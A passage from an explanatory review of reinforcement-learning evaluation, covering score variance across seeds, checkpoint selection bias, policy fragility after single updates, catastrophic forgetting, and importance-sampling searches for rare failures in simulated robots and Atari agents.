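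Space Invaders scores also had two peaks, but only when Clary and colleagues combined the games of all ten policies. A developer could avoid the lower peak there by choosing a better policy. A plot of the combined scores would not distinguish this case from Q\*bert, so readers need to see each policy's scores separately.

PPO's scores on Breakout had no clear peaks and covered nearly the whole range possible on the game's first level. The reported result, 209.3 ± 3.2, looks precise because 3.2 is the standard error. If it was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation is 3.2 × √1,000, or about 100 points.

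The games did not use sticky actions, so the variation probably came from the policies, which choose actions partly at random, and from small differences in how each game began. Clary and colleagues reported scores without examining how the low-scoring games ended, so their results show inconsistent play but not necessarily catastrophic failures.

In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores from single evaluations on Hopper, a simulated robot in MuJoCo, had two peaks for every method tested. The paper therefore plots each run's average over its last five evaluations, which makes the learning curves easier to read but hides how often a run drops to the lower peak.

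### Separating better policies from luckier tests

When two training runs get different scores, one policy may be better or may have had luckier test episodes. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how much each explanation contributes to the difference. The agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and it sees only the squares in front of it.

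Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 agents with a memory and 30 without, and tested each final policy on 64 maps. Each policy then played the same maps three more times, with new random choices of action. The differences between these repeats can only come from luck, which makes it possible to split up the variance of the scores:

variance between runs = S + I/m + N/m,

where m is the number of maps. S is the variance due to real differences between policies, I reflects the fact that different policies find different maps easy, and N is the luck in a single episode.

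Chance during testing explained 16% of the variance for agents with memory and 37% for agents without it. Most of the variance therefore came from real differences between the policies, which longer testing would not have reduced. Detecting a 10-point difference in success rate between the two kinds of agent would take 11 seeds with one test per policy, or nine with three tests per policy.

A yes-or-no measure was much less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca counted the task as "acquired" if an agent succeeded on at least 75% of maps in two consecutive tests during training, which 26 of the 30 agents with a memory did. But replaying the saved checkpoints changed the classification of eight of the 30, and luck accounted for an estimated 76% of the variance. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would require 93 seeds, or 46 with three tests per checkpoint.

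Luck in testing can also affect any count of failed runs. PPO's failed runs on the pendulum task scored so far below the successful ones that luck would hardly change the count. The agents with a memory typically finished with success rates a little above 80%, close enough to the 75% threshold that a few unlucky episodes could push a run below it. The percentages apply to one small task and one algorithm, but researchers could use the same method on Atari or MuJoCo.

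### Why the best-scoring policy looks better than it is

Picking the best of 20 checkpoints inflated the scores of the two LunarLander policies, and picking the best of several training runs also inflates scores. Clary and colleagues explain what makes this bias larger or smaller.

Suppose ten policies each have a true mean score of 200 points, with a standard deviation of 100 points between games. If each plays ten games, the highest of the ten averages will be about 249. With 100 games each, it will be about 215. This upward bias grows with the number of policies and the variation in scores between games, and shrinks with the number of test games.

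Selection can also favour erratic policies. Suppose five steady policies each have a true mean of 210 and a standard deviation of 10, while five erratic ones each have a true mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. After ten games each, an erratic policy will have the highest average about 87% of the time, so a developer who wants to avoid rare failures would often choose the wrong kind of policy. Choosing by the single highest score would favour erratic policies even more.

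Besides retesting the winner, Clary and colleagues suggest statistical corrections for the number of policies compared.

Testing checkpoints on more episodes also reduces the bias. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a task with two-peaked returns, where a checkpoint could look like the best so far just because its test episodes started favourably. To decide how many test episodes to use, the researchers replayed some agents' checkpoints from 100 fixed starting conditions and found that 50 were enough to distinguish typical improvements from luck.

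Small tests are also a problem in language model training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that an agent's headline results fell by 7 to 11 percentage points after its developers replaced a 36-question test with a larger one.

Choosing a checkpoint can still be worthwhile, because policies really do get better and worse during training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO with 30 seeds on five MuJoCo tasks and two simpler ones. They scored the successive policies in each run from 500 starting states and measured how far the latest one had fallen behind the best:

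degradation = (best − latest) / (best − the lower of latest and average),

where "average" is the mean score of all policies so far in the run. The result is 0 if the latest policy is the best yet, and 1 if it has dropped to the run's average or below. The median ranged from 0.02 on a lunar landing task to 0.44 on Walker2d, so the latest Walker2d policy had typically lost almost half of the best policy's lead over the average.

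Echevarrieta and colleagues then tried choosing a checkpoint by testing each one for only five episodes, using different starting states from the 500 used for scoring. The chosen policy beat the latest one in about two thirds of comparisons. Five episodes are enough to notice a large drop in the average score, but far too few to reveal occasional falls.

### What one more update can do

A policy can change a lot in a single update. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that, in a typical DQN run on Atari, one update changes the preferred action in about 10% of all game situations. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how one update changes the returns of simulated robots. They mainly used Brax, a simulator that can run many robots in parallel and has its own versions of Ant (a four-legged robot), HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

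The experiment had three steps:

1. Rahn and colleagues trained TD3, SAC and PPO with 20 seeds each and saved ten policies from every run, which gave them 600 policies.
2. They made 1,000 new versions of each policy. Every version started from the same saved policy and received one ordinary training update, calculated from a different random batch of data.
3. They ran each new version for up to 1,000 time steps from the same starting position and recorded its return.

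The simulator and the policies were deterministic during these tests, so any difference in return between two versions of a policy could only have come from the update.

To measure how often an update ruins a policy, Rahn and colleagues defined the left-tail probability:

LTP = P(0 ≤ R < ½ × mode),

where R is the return after one update and the mode is the most common return. If most versions of a policy score around 4,000 and 50 of the 1,000 score below 2,000, the left-tail probability is 5%. They used the mode because it describes what the policy normally does, whereas failures pull down the mean.

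For many policies, one more training update had some chance of producing a policy that scored less than half the usual return. For the worst, this left-tail probability was roughly 10%. It varied widely among policies with similar average returns, so the average did not show which ones were fragile.

Two Hopper policies trained with SAC had similar returns. One moved with a curved gait that was sometimes faster than the other's but often failed after an update. The other hopped upright and stayed stable.

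The left-tail probability is zero even for a policy that always scores badly, because such a policy never falls far below its own usual score. It also misses late failures. A robot that earns reward at a steady rate and falls after 600 of 1,000 steps keeps 60% of its usual return, so the fall does not count as a failure.

### How the updated policies fail

A low return could mean that an update made the robot slightly worse at every step, or that the robot moved normally until something went wrong. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues picked ten fragile TD3 policies on each task. For each policy, they compared a successful version with a failing version, each produced by a single update to the original.

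They plotted the total reward of one version against that of the other over the episode. In nearly every pair, the two robots earned reward at almost exactly the same rate at first. Then the failing robot made a sudden misstep and earned little or nothing, while the other carried on. On Walker2d, the misstep ended the episode. On HalfCheetah, where falling doesn't end the episode, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered.

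Someone watching the reward would see no sign of the coming misstep and so have no reason to stop the robot in time. The researchers deliberately chose fragile policies, so the pairs show how these failures happen but not how common they are.

Rahn and colleagues found similar left-tail probabilities on Ant and Walker2d when they started robots from other states that had occurred during training, so the failures were not specific to one starting position. In smaller experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite, returns also varied widely after one update. PPO's returns on four Atari games varied considerably too, but in different patterns that the left-tail probability did not describe well.

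A developer who stops training and tests the saved policy avoids the risk that a further update will ruin it. Rahn and colleagues suggest that fragile policies might also perform badly under other small changes, such as the move from a simulator to a real robot. That is plausible, since an unstable gait leaves little room for error, but they did not test it.

They also trained new networks to imitate existing TD3 policies. The copies' average returns closely followed those of the originals on three of the four tasks. The correlation between the copies' left-tail probabilities and those of the originals was 0.98 on HalfCheetah but only 0.22 on Walker2d. A copy can therefore match a policy's average return without being as stable.

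### Moving to a more stable policy

Fragile and stable policies from the same training run turned out to be closely connected. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of policies with similar returns and blended their network weights in different proportions:

blend = α × (weights of policy 1) + (1 − α) × (weights of policy 2), with α between 0 and 1.

Blends of two policies from the same run usually worked about as well as the originals, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two. Blends of policies from different runs often failed completely. Within a run, one can therefore move gradually from a fragile policy to a stable one without passing through bad policies.

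Rahn and colleagues also tested a way to find a stable policy when a developer does not already have one to move towards. Before accepting an update, their method estimates the returns after one further update, both from the current policy and from the proposed one. It rejects the proposed update if the average of the worst 10% of these returns (the CVaR) would be lower from the proposed policy by more than a small tolerance. Over 40 training steps, the method lowered the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 training did, but every decision requires many test episodes.

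In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tested this rejection method with PPO on the same four Brax tasks, using ten seeds. They compared it with their own method, which needs less computation. Their method trains a network to predict the whole range of possible returns and steers the policy away from situations where extreme returns are likely. The table shows the standard deviation of returns after one update.

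| Task | Ordinary PPO | Rejecting updates | Avoiding extreme returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 196 |

Both methods made returns more consistent on three tasks and less consistent on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues point out that PPO's return predictions were most accurate on HalfCheetah, so there may have been less to correct there. That explanation fits the results, but four tasks are too few to confirm it.

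The table also does not show whether either method prevented failures. A standard deviation can fall because there are fewer bad returns or fewer unusually good ones. The left-tail probability would have distinguished the two, but Jabs and colleagues did not report it.

*Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) describes a similar method that runs test episodes after each proposed update, then accepts the update, rejects it or blends the old and new policies. With PPO, TRPO and DDPG, this reduced collapses and mostly matched or improved returns. The paper leaves Atari for future work and notes that the extra test episodes may add a lot of computation in demanding simulators.

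### Catastrophes that return during continued learning

An agent that keeps learning can also forget to avoid past mistakes. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes how this can happen with DQN. The agent has accidents early in training and learns to avoid them. As it improves, its stored experience contains fewer and fewer accidents, until the network no longer learns from any. The policy can then drift back towards the same mistakes.

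A larger penalty does not solve this problem, because a penalty of any size has no effect on learning once the examples that contain it are gone from the agent's memory.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right at each step and earns more reward higher up, but falls off after going too far. The solution is to climb to a certain height and step back whenever the player goes above it. DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it began to move right in every position and fell off the edge. On Cart-Pole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, DQN eventually failed at a constant rate, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

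Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability F of a catastrophe within the next few steps. DQN normally adjusts its prediction towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action. The new method subtracts a penalty:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, Q is the predicted return, γ is the discount and λ is the strength of the fear. The second network trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, and the dangerous ones stay in its memory permanently.

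In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 attempts. On Cart-Pole, when the fear network learned to recognise only the last five steps before a failure, the warning came too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps.

They also prove a limit on how much the fear penalty can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger, the average reward per step falls by at most λε. With ε = 1% and λ = 0.5, their setting for Atari, the limit is 0.005. Adventure Seeker used λ = 40, which gives a much weaker limit of 0.4 for the same ε.

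For the Atari tests, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe:

| Game | Reward with intrinsic fear | Catastrophes with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher than DQN | About the same rate as DQN |
| Asteroids | Higher than DQN | Fewer than DQN |
| Freeway | Learned quickly, while DQN scored zero | Fewer than DQN |

Seaquest shows how an average can hide a safety problem. The new agent scored higher than DQN but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to accept lost lives in exchange for more points.

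These results are weaker evidence for forgetting than the simple games are. On Freeway, DQN never earned a reward within the time limit, so it had no good policy to forget. The fear penalty probably helped by giving the agent something to learn from before it first crossed the road. Even on the simple games, forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Lipton and colleagues also tried training DQN more often on its past catastrophes, which should have reduced forgetting, but this did not improve on ordinary DQN.

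More recent work confirms that forgetting happens, but under different conditions. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to park a simulated car in a perpendicular space and then practised diagonal parking. Agents trained with the PPO and Drama algorithms became worse at perpendicular parking after the switch. In Lipton and colleagues' experiments, the task stayed the same, but accidents disappeared from the agent's experience as it learned to avoid them. Echevarrieta and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Fedus and colleagues that is closer to Lipton's experiments because it found interference between different parts of learning within single Atari games.

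Developers can avoid this kind of forgetting by stopping training before release. If a system has to keep learning in use, they need to test it repeatedly, because a policy that had no failures last month may fail after further updates.

### How rare a failure these tests can find

None of these experiments could reliably detect a failure that happens once in 100,000 episodes. A policy with that failure rate has a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in 100 games, and it would have to play about 300,000 games for that chance to reach 95%. Even if all 150 of Clary and colleagues' policies had this failure rate, their 15,000 games would have only a 14% chance of including at least one failure.

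Rahn and colleagues' experiment has a similar limit because it tried only 1,000 updates on each policy. If one in 100,000 updates ruins a policy, 1,000 updates have a 1% chance of including one that does. Across all 600 policies, about six ruined versions would appear on average, but nearly all of the policies would show none and look safe.

Each of the 1,000 updated versions of the policy has different weights and runs once from the same starting position, so 50 failures would not mean that the original policy fails in 5% of its episodes. Measuring that risk requires replaying the original policy from many starting positions.

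## Experiments that search for failures

Random testing is slow to find failures in a good policy because they are rare. Testers can find them much faster by starting episodes in the situations most likely to cause failure. If they record how they chose those situations, they can also estimate how often the policy would fail under normal conditions.

Uesato and colleagues tried both on two simulated tasks. In the first, a humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite has to stay standing, and an episode counts as a catastrophic failure if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The starting poses came from recordings of another agent. The researchers left out recordings that ended in a fall, so a failure could not be due to an impossible starting pose.

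Researchers trained five agents for nearly 300,000 episodes each and tested the most reliable saved version of each. The median agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to show in its average score. In a test of 300,000 episodes, about as long as its training, that agent would still have a 6.5% chance of never falling, and ordinary tests are far shorter.

### Looking first where weaker agents fell

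A network can learn to predict falls only from examples of falls, and a good agent provides very few. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. Their search has four steps:

1. During training, record each episode's starting pose and whether the agent fell. Also record how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. Ignore the earliest episodes, when the agent fell very often.
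2. Train a network to predict the probability of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of noise.
3. Draw 10,000 random starting poses and choose the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall.
4. Run the finished agent from that pose. If it stays up, draw 10,000 new poses and try again.

The search draws new poses each time so that it doesn't keep testing one that the network wrongly rates as dangerous. If the network's predictions were perfect, repeatedly testing the most dangerous pose would be the fastest way to find a failure.

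In the second task, agents drove a car around random tracks in the racing simulator TORCS, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, with the range across five agents in brackets.

| Test method | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| Starts that failed in training | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | No failures found |
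| Highest predicted risk first | 33 (19–56) | 5 (3–11) |

Replaying failed starts is simple and often beats random testing, but an agent can learn to handle those starts and still fail from others. This happened with one humanoid agent, and the researchers had to go back to random tests to find a fall.

The search is fast mainly because a prediction takes much less computation than an episode. In 33 tests, the network screens 330,000 poses. Running the agent from all of them would produce about three falls on average, so the search finds only some of the failures among the poses it screens. It took about six minutes to find a fall, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Training the network took another 70 minutes, but the search was still about 60 times faster with that time included.

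Screening more poses per test helped further. With 100,000 poses instead of 10,000, the median number of tests fell from 33 to 11.

### How to turn chosen tests into a failure rate

About one in 33 of the chosen tests ended in a fall, which says little about the rate under normal conditions. Uesato and colleagues corrected for the choice of tests with importance sampling, a standard statistical method that gives each test a weight:

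w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of starting state x under normal conditions and q(x) is the probability that the tester chooses it. The estimated failure rate after n tests is

(1/n) × [w(x₁)c₁ + w(x₂)c₂ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ],

where c is 1 for a test that fails and 0 for one that doesn't. A failure from a start that the tester chose far more often than normal therefore counts for very little.

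Suppose 1% of starting poses are awkward, and a policy falls in one out of 100 episodes that start from awkward poses but never in the others. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 random episodes has about a 10% chance of including a fall. If the tester starts half of the 1,000 episodes from awkward poses, about five will end in a fall. Each fall gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

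The estimate is unbiased as long as the tester has some chance of choosing every start that can lead to a failure. The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies from one repetition to the next. Uesato and colleagues show that it varies least when

q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x),

where f(x) is the probability of failure from x. Of two equally common starts, one that fails 100 times as often should get ten times as many tests. The square root leaves some tests for safer starts, where a single failure has a large weight and can change the estimate considerably.

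Nobody knows the exact probability of failure from each starting state, so the researchers used the network's predictions. They drew a starting state at random and kept it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. If they didn't keep it, they drew another.

On the humanoid task, the researchers' method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Random testing needed 510,000 episodes, in which an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall fewer than five times on average. On the driving task, their method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. To check the estimates, the researchers measured the true rates separately with 20 million random humanoid episodes and 5 million driving episodes.

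If the true failure rate is one in 110,000, any estimate between one in 330,000 and one in 37,000 is within a factor of three and would count as correct. Such estimates are precise enough to distinguish a policy that falls once in 1,000 episodes from one that falls once in 100,000, but not to distinguish two policies with similar rates.

### Choosing among policies that never failed in testing

Uesato and colleagues also used these estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so the researchers would have had to pick one of those at random. With importance sampling, they quickly identified the weak versions and selected a version that was more than three times as reliable as the choice based on random testing.

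The researchers ran each of the 50 versions for 160,000 random episodes to measure its reliability, which took 231 days of processor time. Two versions never fell in these episodes. Reliability went up and down during training, and the last version was not the most reliable. Average return usually rises as training continues, so a developer who keeps the latest checkpoint because of its high average could pass over a much safer one.

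Uesato and colleagues' explanation resembles Lipton and colleagues' account of forgetting: a good agent has few failures to learn from.

### Failures under altered conditions

All of these tests used starting states that could also occur in an ordinary random test, but other searches change the environment itself. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that, on average, navigate computer-generated 3D mazes as well as people do. They searched for mazes that made the agents fail and found surprisingly simple ones in which an agent never reached the goal.

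*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the search as repeatedly adjusting the maze to lower the agent's expected reward. It reports that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure. The mazes from the search stayed difficult even after the researchers removed many of the walls, so the agents did not fail because the mazes were complex.

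Mazes that caused one agent to fail also caused others to fail, including some with very different network designs. The likely cause is something the agents shared, such as the kinds of mazes they had trained on, since one unlucky training run cannot explain failures across several agents.

These results do not show how often an agent fails in ordinary mazes. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, point out that the search can create mazes that the training program could not have generated. For such a maze, p(x) is zero in the importance-sampling formula, so a failure there adds nothing to the estimated rate. It is an important warning mainly for people who plan to use the agent outside the usual mazes.

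Biagiola and Tonella's own tool, Indago, varies the starting conditions within the limits used in training. On MuJoCo's Humanoid task, for example, each starting position and velocity stays within 0.03 of its standard value. Indago repeatedly modifies a set of starting conditions to raise the predicted probability of failure, whereas Uesato and colleagues' method draws a random sample and picks the set with the highest predicted probability of failure.

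Indago found 50% more failures than that sampling method across Humanoid, a parking task and a driving task. All three agents had succeeded in every one of their last 100 training episodes, so a developer looking only at those episodes would have missed these failures. The extra failures are useful for finding weaknesses, but counting them does not give a failure rate, because the search does not choose starting conditions with known probabilities.

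### Do weak and strong agents fail in related ways?

Predicting a good agent's failures from those of its weaker versions works only if they struggle with similar starts. They do not have to fail equally often. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the probability of failure is

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of start x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. If the network learns g correctly but gets h wrong by a factor of ten, every prediction for the agent is wrong by the same factor. The riskiest starts are still the riskiest, and q(x) stays the same because it depends only on the relative sizes of the predictions.

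Real agents do not follow this formula exactly. Biagiola and Tonella note that an agent may have failed in training only because it was trying a random action, and may since have learned to handle the same starting conditions.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption directly on MuJoCo's Humanoid by running the final agent from 10,658 starts taken from the training records. The agent stayed upright from 439 starts that had led to a fall in training, but fell from 406 others that had not. The table breaks these results down by whether the start had led to a fall in training, assuming that 7% had, the share that Xu and colleagues report.

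| Result in training | Number of starts | Share that led to a fall with the final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | About 740 | 41% |
| Stayed up | About 9,900 | 4% |

A start that had caused a fall in training was therefore about ten times as likely as the others to cause one with the final agent, which is enough to make a search worthwhile. But more than half of the final agent's falls came from starts that had gone well in training, so testing only the starts that had failed in training would have missed them.

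Some of these changes may be due to luck, because Xu and colleagues ran the final agent only once from each start and the outcome is partly random. Their agent also fell in 6.6% of episodes, so the results do not show whether the connection holds for an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes. The best evidence at such low rates is Uesato and colleagues' check against 20 million random episodes, but it covered only one humanoid task.

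If the assumption is false, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Suppose the policy in the earlier example has developed a new weakness that no previous version had, and now also falls once in 10,000 episodes from ordinary poses. Its true failure rate is about one in 5,000. The tester still runs 500 episodes from awkward poses and 500 from ordinary ones:

- There is a 95% chance that none of the ordinary starts leads to a fall. The tester then estimates a failure rate of about one in 10,000, half the true rate.
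- Otherwise, at least one ordinary start leads to a fall. A single such fall has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, which raises the estimate to about one in 480, roughly ten times the true rate.

The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare high results balance the common low ones over many repetitions. But a tester who runs the experiment once will probably get an estimate that is too low, and nothing in the results will show that it is wrong.

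Uesato and colleagues took two precautions against this. Their humanoid network compares each new pose with the 32 most similar ones in the training records and predicts

(b + total weight of similar poses that led to a fall) / (2b + total weight of all similar poses),

where closer poses have larger weights and b is a number the network learns. If no recorded pose is close, the prediction approaches 50%, so the tester will try unfamiliar poses often. This does not help with a familiar pose that has only recently become dangerous.

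They also suggest running random tests alongside the chosen ones and using the random results if they include several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes. But it helps only when failures are common enough for random testing to find them, and testers need importance sampling most when failures are too rare for that.

### Newer methods for robots and other systems

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve the predictions by training a world model on the agent's training records and using it to simulate the whole episode that would follow from a given start. The table shows the average number of new failures each method found in 50 tests, excluding exact copies of starts that had already failed in training. The learned methods combine ten networks, and the figure for random testing is calculated from the agent's failure rate of 6.6%.

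| Method on Humanoid | New failures in 50 tests |
|---|---|
| Random starts | About 3 |
| Predict failure directly from the start, test the riskiest first | 14.3 |
| Best competing method | 17.6 |
| Simulate the episode, test the riskiest first | 21.5 |

The new method clearly beat the one in the second row, which is close to Uesato and colleagues' approach, but its lead over the best competing method could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

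On Humanoid, Xu and colleagues could predict failures almost as well without simulating the episode, using the world model's representation of the start, so simulation was not the main reason for the improvement. They suggest that the starting pose largely determines whether the robot keeps its balance. Simulation helped much more in a driving task, where a crash depends on how the car handles a series of bends.

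In the driving task, one search produced about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 were exact copies of failures from training, and leaving them out reduced the count to about four. Earlier studies had counted such copies as successes for the search, which made some searches look more effective than they were.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, applied importance sampling to disturbances that occur throughout an episode. Their simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, walks in MuJoCo over ground with bumps and hollows. At each step, the test program chooses one of 10,000 possible bumps or hollows. A learned model estimates which ones are most likely to make the robot fail, and the program chooses those more often. Each choice has its own weight, and the weight of the whole episode is the product of them all:

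W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T.

Such a product can become extremely large or small. If every weight in a 30-step episode were 0.5, the product would be about one in a billion, and a failure in that episode would hardly count. The program therefore goes back to choosing at random when the estimated risk is low or when the running product reaches a limit. When it does favour risky terrain, it still makes 1% of its choices at random, so no bump or hollow has zero probability.

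From about 120,000 weighted test episodes, He and colleagues estimated that the original policy would fail in 3.6 of every 10,000 random episodes. At that rate, 120,000 random episodes would have included about 43 failures. The weighted test included at least 681, the number of episodes where the original policy failed and an improved version succeeded. The improved version switches to a second policy, trained on dangerous terrain, when the estimated risk is high. It failed about 1.5 times in 10,000.

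Both rates are calculated as if all 10,000 bumps and hollows were equally common. On real ground, some are much more common than others, so the rates would be different.

He and colleagues used the same risk model to choose training terrain, decide when to switch policies and choose test terrain. If the model underestimates the danger of a certain kind of bump, the robot gets little practice on such bumps, may not switch to the safer policy when it meets one, and rarely meets one in testing. The test would then probably miss the weakness left by training. Using a separately trained risk model for testing would reduce this problem.

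They also tried the method on a real robot arm that picks up a banana and puts it on a plate. After 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy and 3.7% for the improved one. The 95% intervals were wide, at 6.2–16.7% and 1.3–6.6%. One reason is that a few trials had much larger weights than the rest. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)² / (W₁² + W₂² + … + Wₙ²),

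which equals n when all the weights are the same. Here it was 12.4, so the 50 trials were roughly as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. Failures of several per cent are also common enough to study with ordinary trials. The advantage of weighting is greater for rarer failures, but so is the damage from an inaccurate risk model.

These newer experiments test more realistic disturbances, but the failures in them are no rarer than those in Uesato and colleagues' 2018 study. Compared with the median humanoid in that study, the Go2 originally failed about 40 times as often, and the Humanoid agent in Xu and colleagues' tests failed thousands of times as often.

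*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with a search for dangerous regions to certify the probability of failure for a whole set of starting states. A developer could use this result to decide which states a system can safely start from, instead of relying on one failure rate for all conditions.

*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), which studies power cuts, uses predictions without changing which situations the tester samples. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the predicted risk from the outcome of each random test, averages the results, and adds back the average predicted risk under normal conditions. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Because the tests are still random, the tester needs enough of them to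 include some failures, which would make the method hard to use on a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes.

Choosing the starting state also helps little when a failure depends mostly on the agent's own random choices during the episode. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this problem for language models. They adjust a copy of the model's weights to make the rare event more likely, sample from the altered copy, and use importance sampling to estimate how often the event occurs in the original model. They tested it on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion. A similar method might work for PPO, which also chooses actions at random, but Yang and colleagues did not test theirs on robots or games.

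## Whether counting the worst runs changes which algorithm looks best

Some algorithms with the best average score rank lower when researchers compare their worst runs or episodes. Others lead by so much that they rank first either way. Chan and colleagues compared nine algorithms by their typical scores and by a set of reliability measures, and the two rankings often differed.

### Seven measures of reliability

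Chan and colleagues measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They measure risk with CVaR, the average of the worst few results. They apply both to three kinds of variation:

| Variation | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within one training run | Spread of the changes from one test to the next | Worst changes between tests (short-term) and worst drawdowns (long-term) |
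| Across training runs | Spread of the runs' scores | Average final score of the worst runs |
| Across repeated tests of one trained policy | Spread of the test scores | Average of the worst test scores |

Measures of spread and risk can lead to different conclusions about the same algorithm. If 18 of 20 runs score 900 and two score 0, the interquartile range is zero, which suggests consistent results, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the runs. The average of the worst 10% is also zero, but because both of those runs failed completely.

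Chan and colleagues measure variation over time using changes in the score from one test to the next instead of the score itself. Otherwise, an algorithm that improved steadily by 100 points per test would look unstable because its scores cover a wide range.

### How drawdown works

Drawdown is a measure from finance. It is the distance between the current score and the best score so far:

D_T = R_T − max(R₁, R₂, …, R_T),

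where R_T is the score at test T. Suppose a researcher tests a policy ten times during one training run:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 400 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 800 | 500 | 900 |
| Best so far | 100 | 400 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 800 | 800 | 900 |
| Change since last test | – | +300 | +300 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | +500 | −300 | +400 |
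| Drawdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −200 | −300 | −400 | 0 | −300 | 0 |

The largest sudden drop is 300 points, at test 9. The score falls further between tests 3 and 7, by 400 points, but never by more than 100 at a time, so only the drawdown shows the full decline. The worst 20% of the ten drawdowns are −400 and −300, so the CVaR is their average, −350. A table of final scores would list 900 and show neither decline.

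Drawdown depends on how often the researcher tests. Someone who ran only the even-numbered tests would see scores of 400, 600, 400, 800 and 900, and a largest drawdown of just 200 points. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against comparing drawdowns from experiments with different testing schedules.

*Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) uses this measure to compare how likely training methods are to lose learned behaviour suddenly.

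### The best median scores did not bring the best reliability

Chan and colleagues trained SAC, TD3, PPO, DDPG and the older REINFORCE algorithm on MuJoCo tasks including Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Walker2d. They trained each algorithm 30 times per task, for two million steps per run, then tested the last checkpoint of every run 30 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

Variation tends to grow with the score, so the researchers divided each measure by the algorithm's own performance. They ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks. To check whether a difference between two algorithms could be chance, they shuffled the runs between them 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the original groups.

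SAC and TD3 had the best median scores during training and were about equal. SAC beat TD3 on every reliability measure during training, which is a reason to prefer SAC that the medians do not show. After training, both did relatively poorly on spread and risk, despite having the best medians.

The risk measure in this last result is divided by performance, so the poor ranks of SAC and TD3 don't establish that their worst episodes scored lower than PPO's. Suppose one policy has a median score of 5,000 and averages 2,500 in its worst episodes, while another has a median of 2,000 and averages 1,600 in its worst. The second ranks better on risk because its worst episodes average 80% of its median, compared with 50% for the first. But the first policy's worst episodes still average more than the second's median.

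Chan and colleagues also tuned each algorithm's settings for final performance. Settings chosen for reliability might have produced a different ranking.

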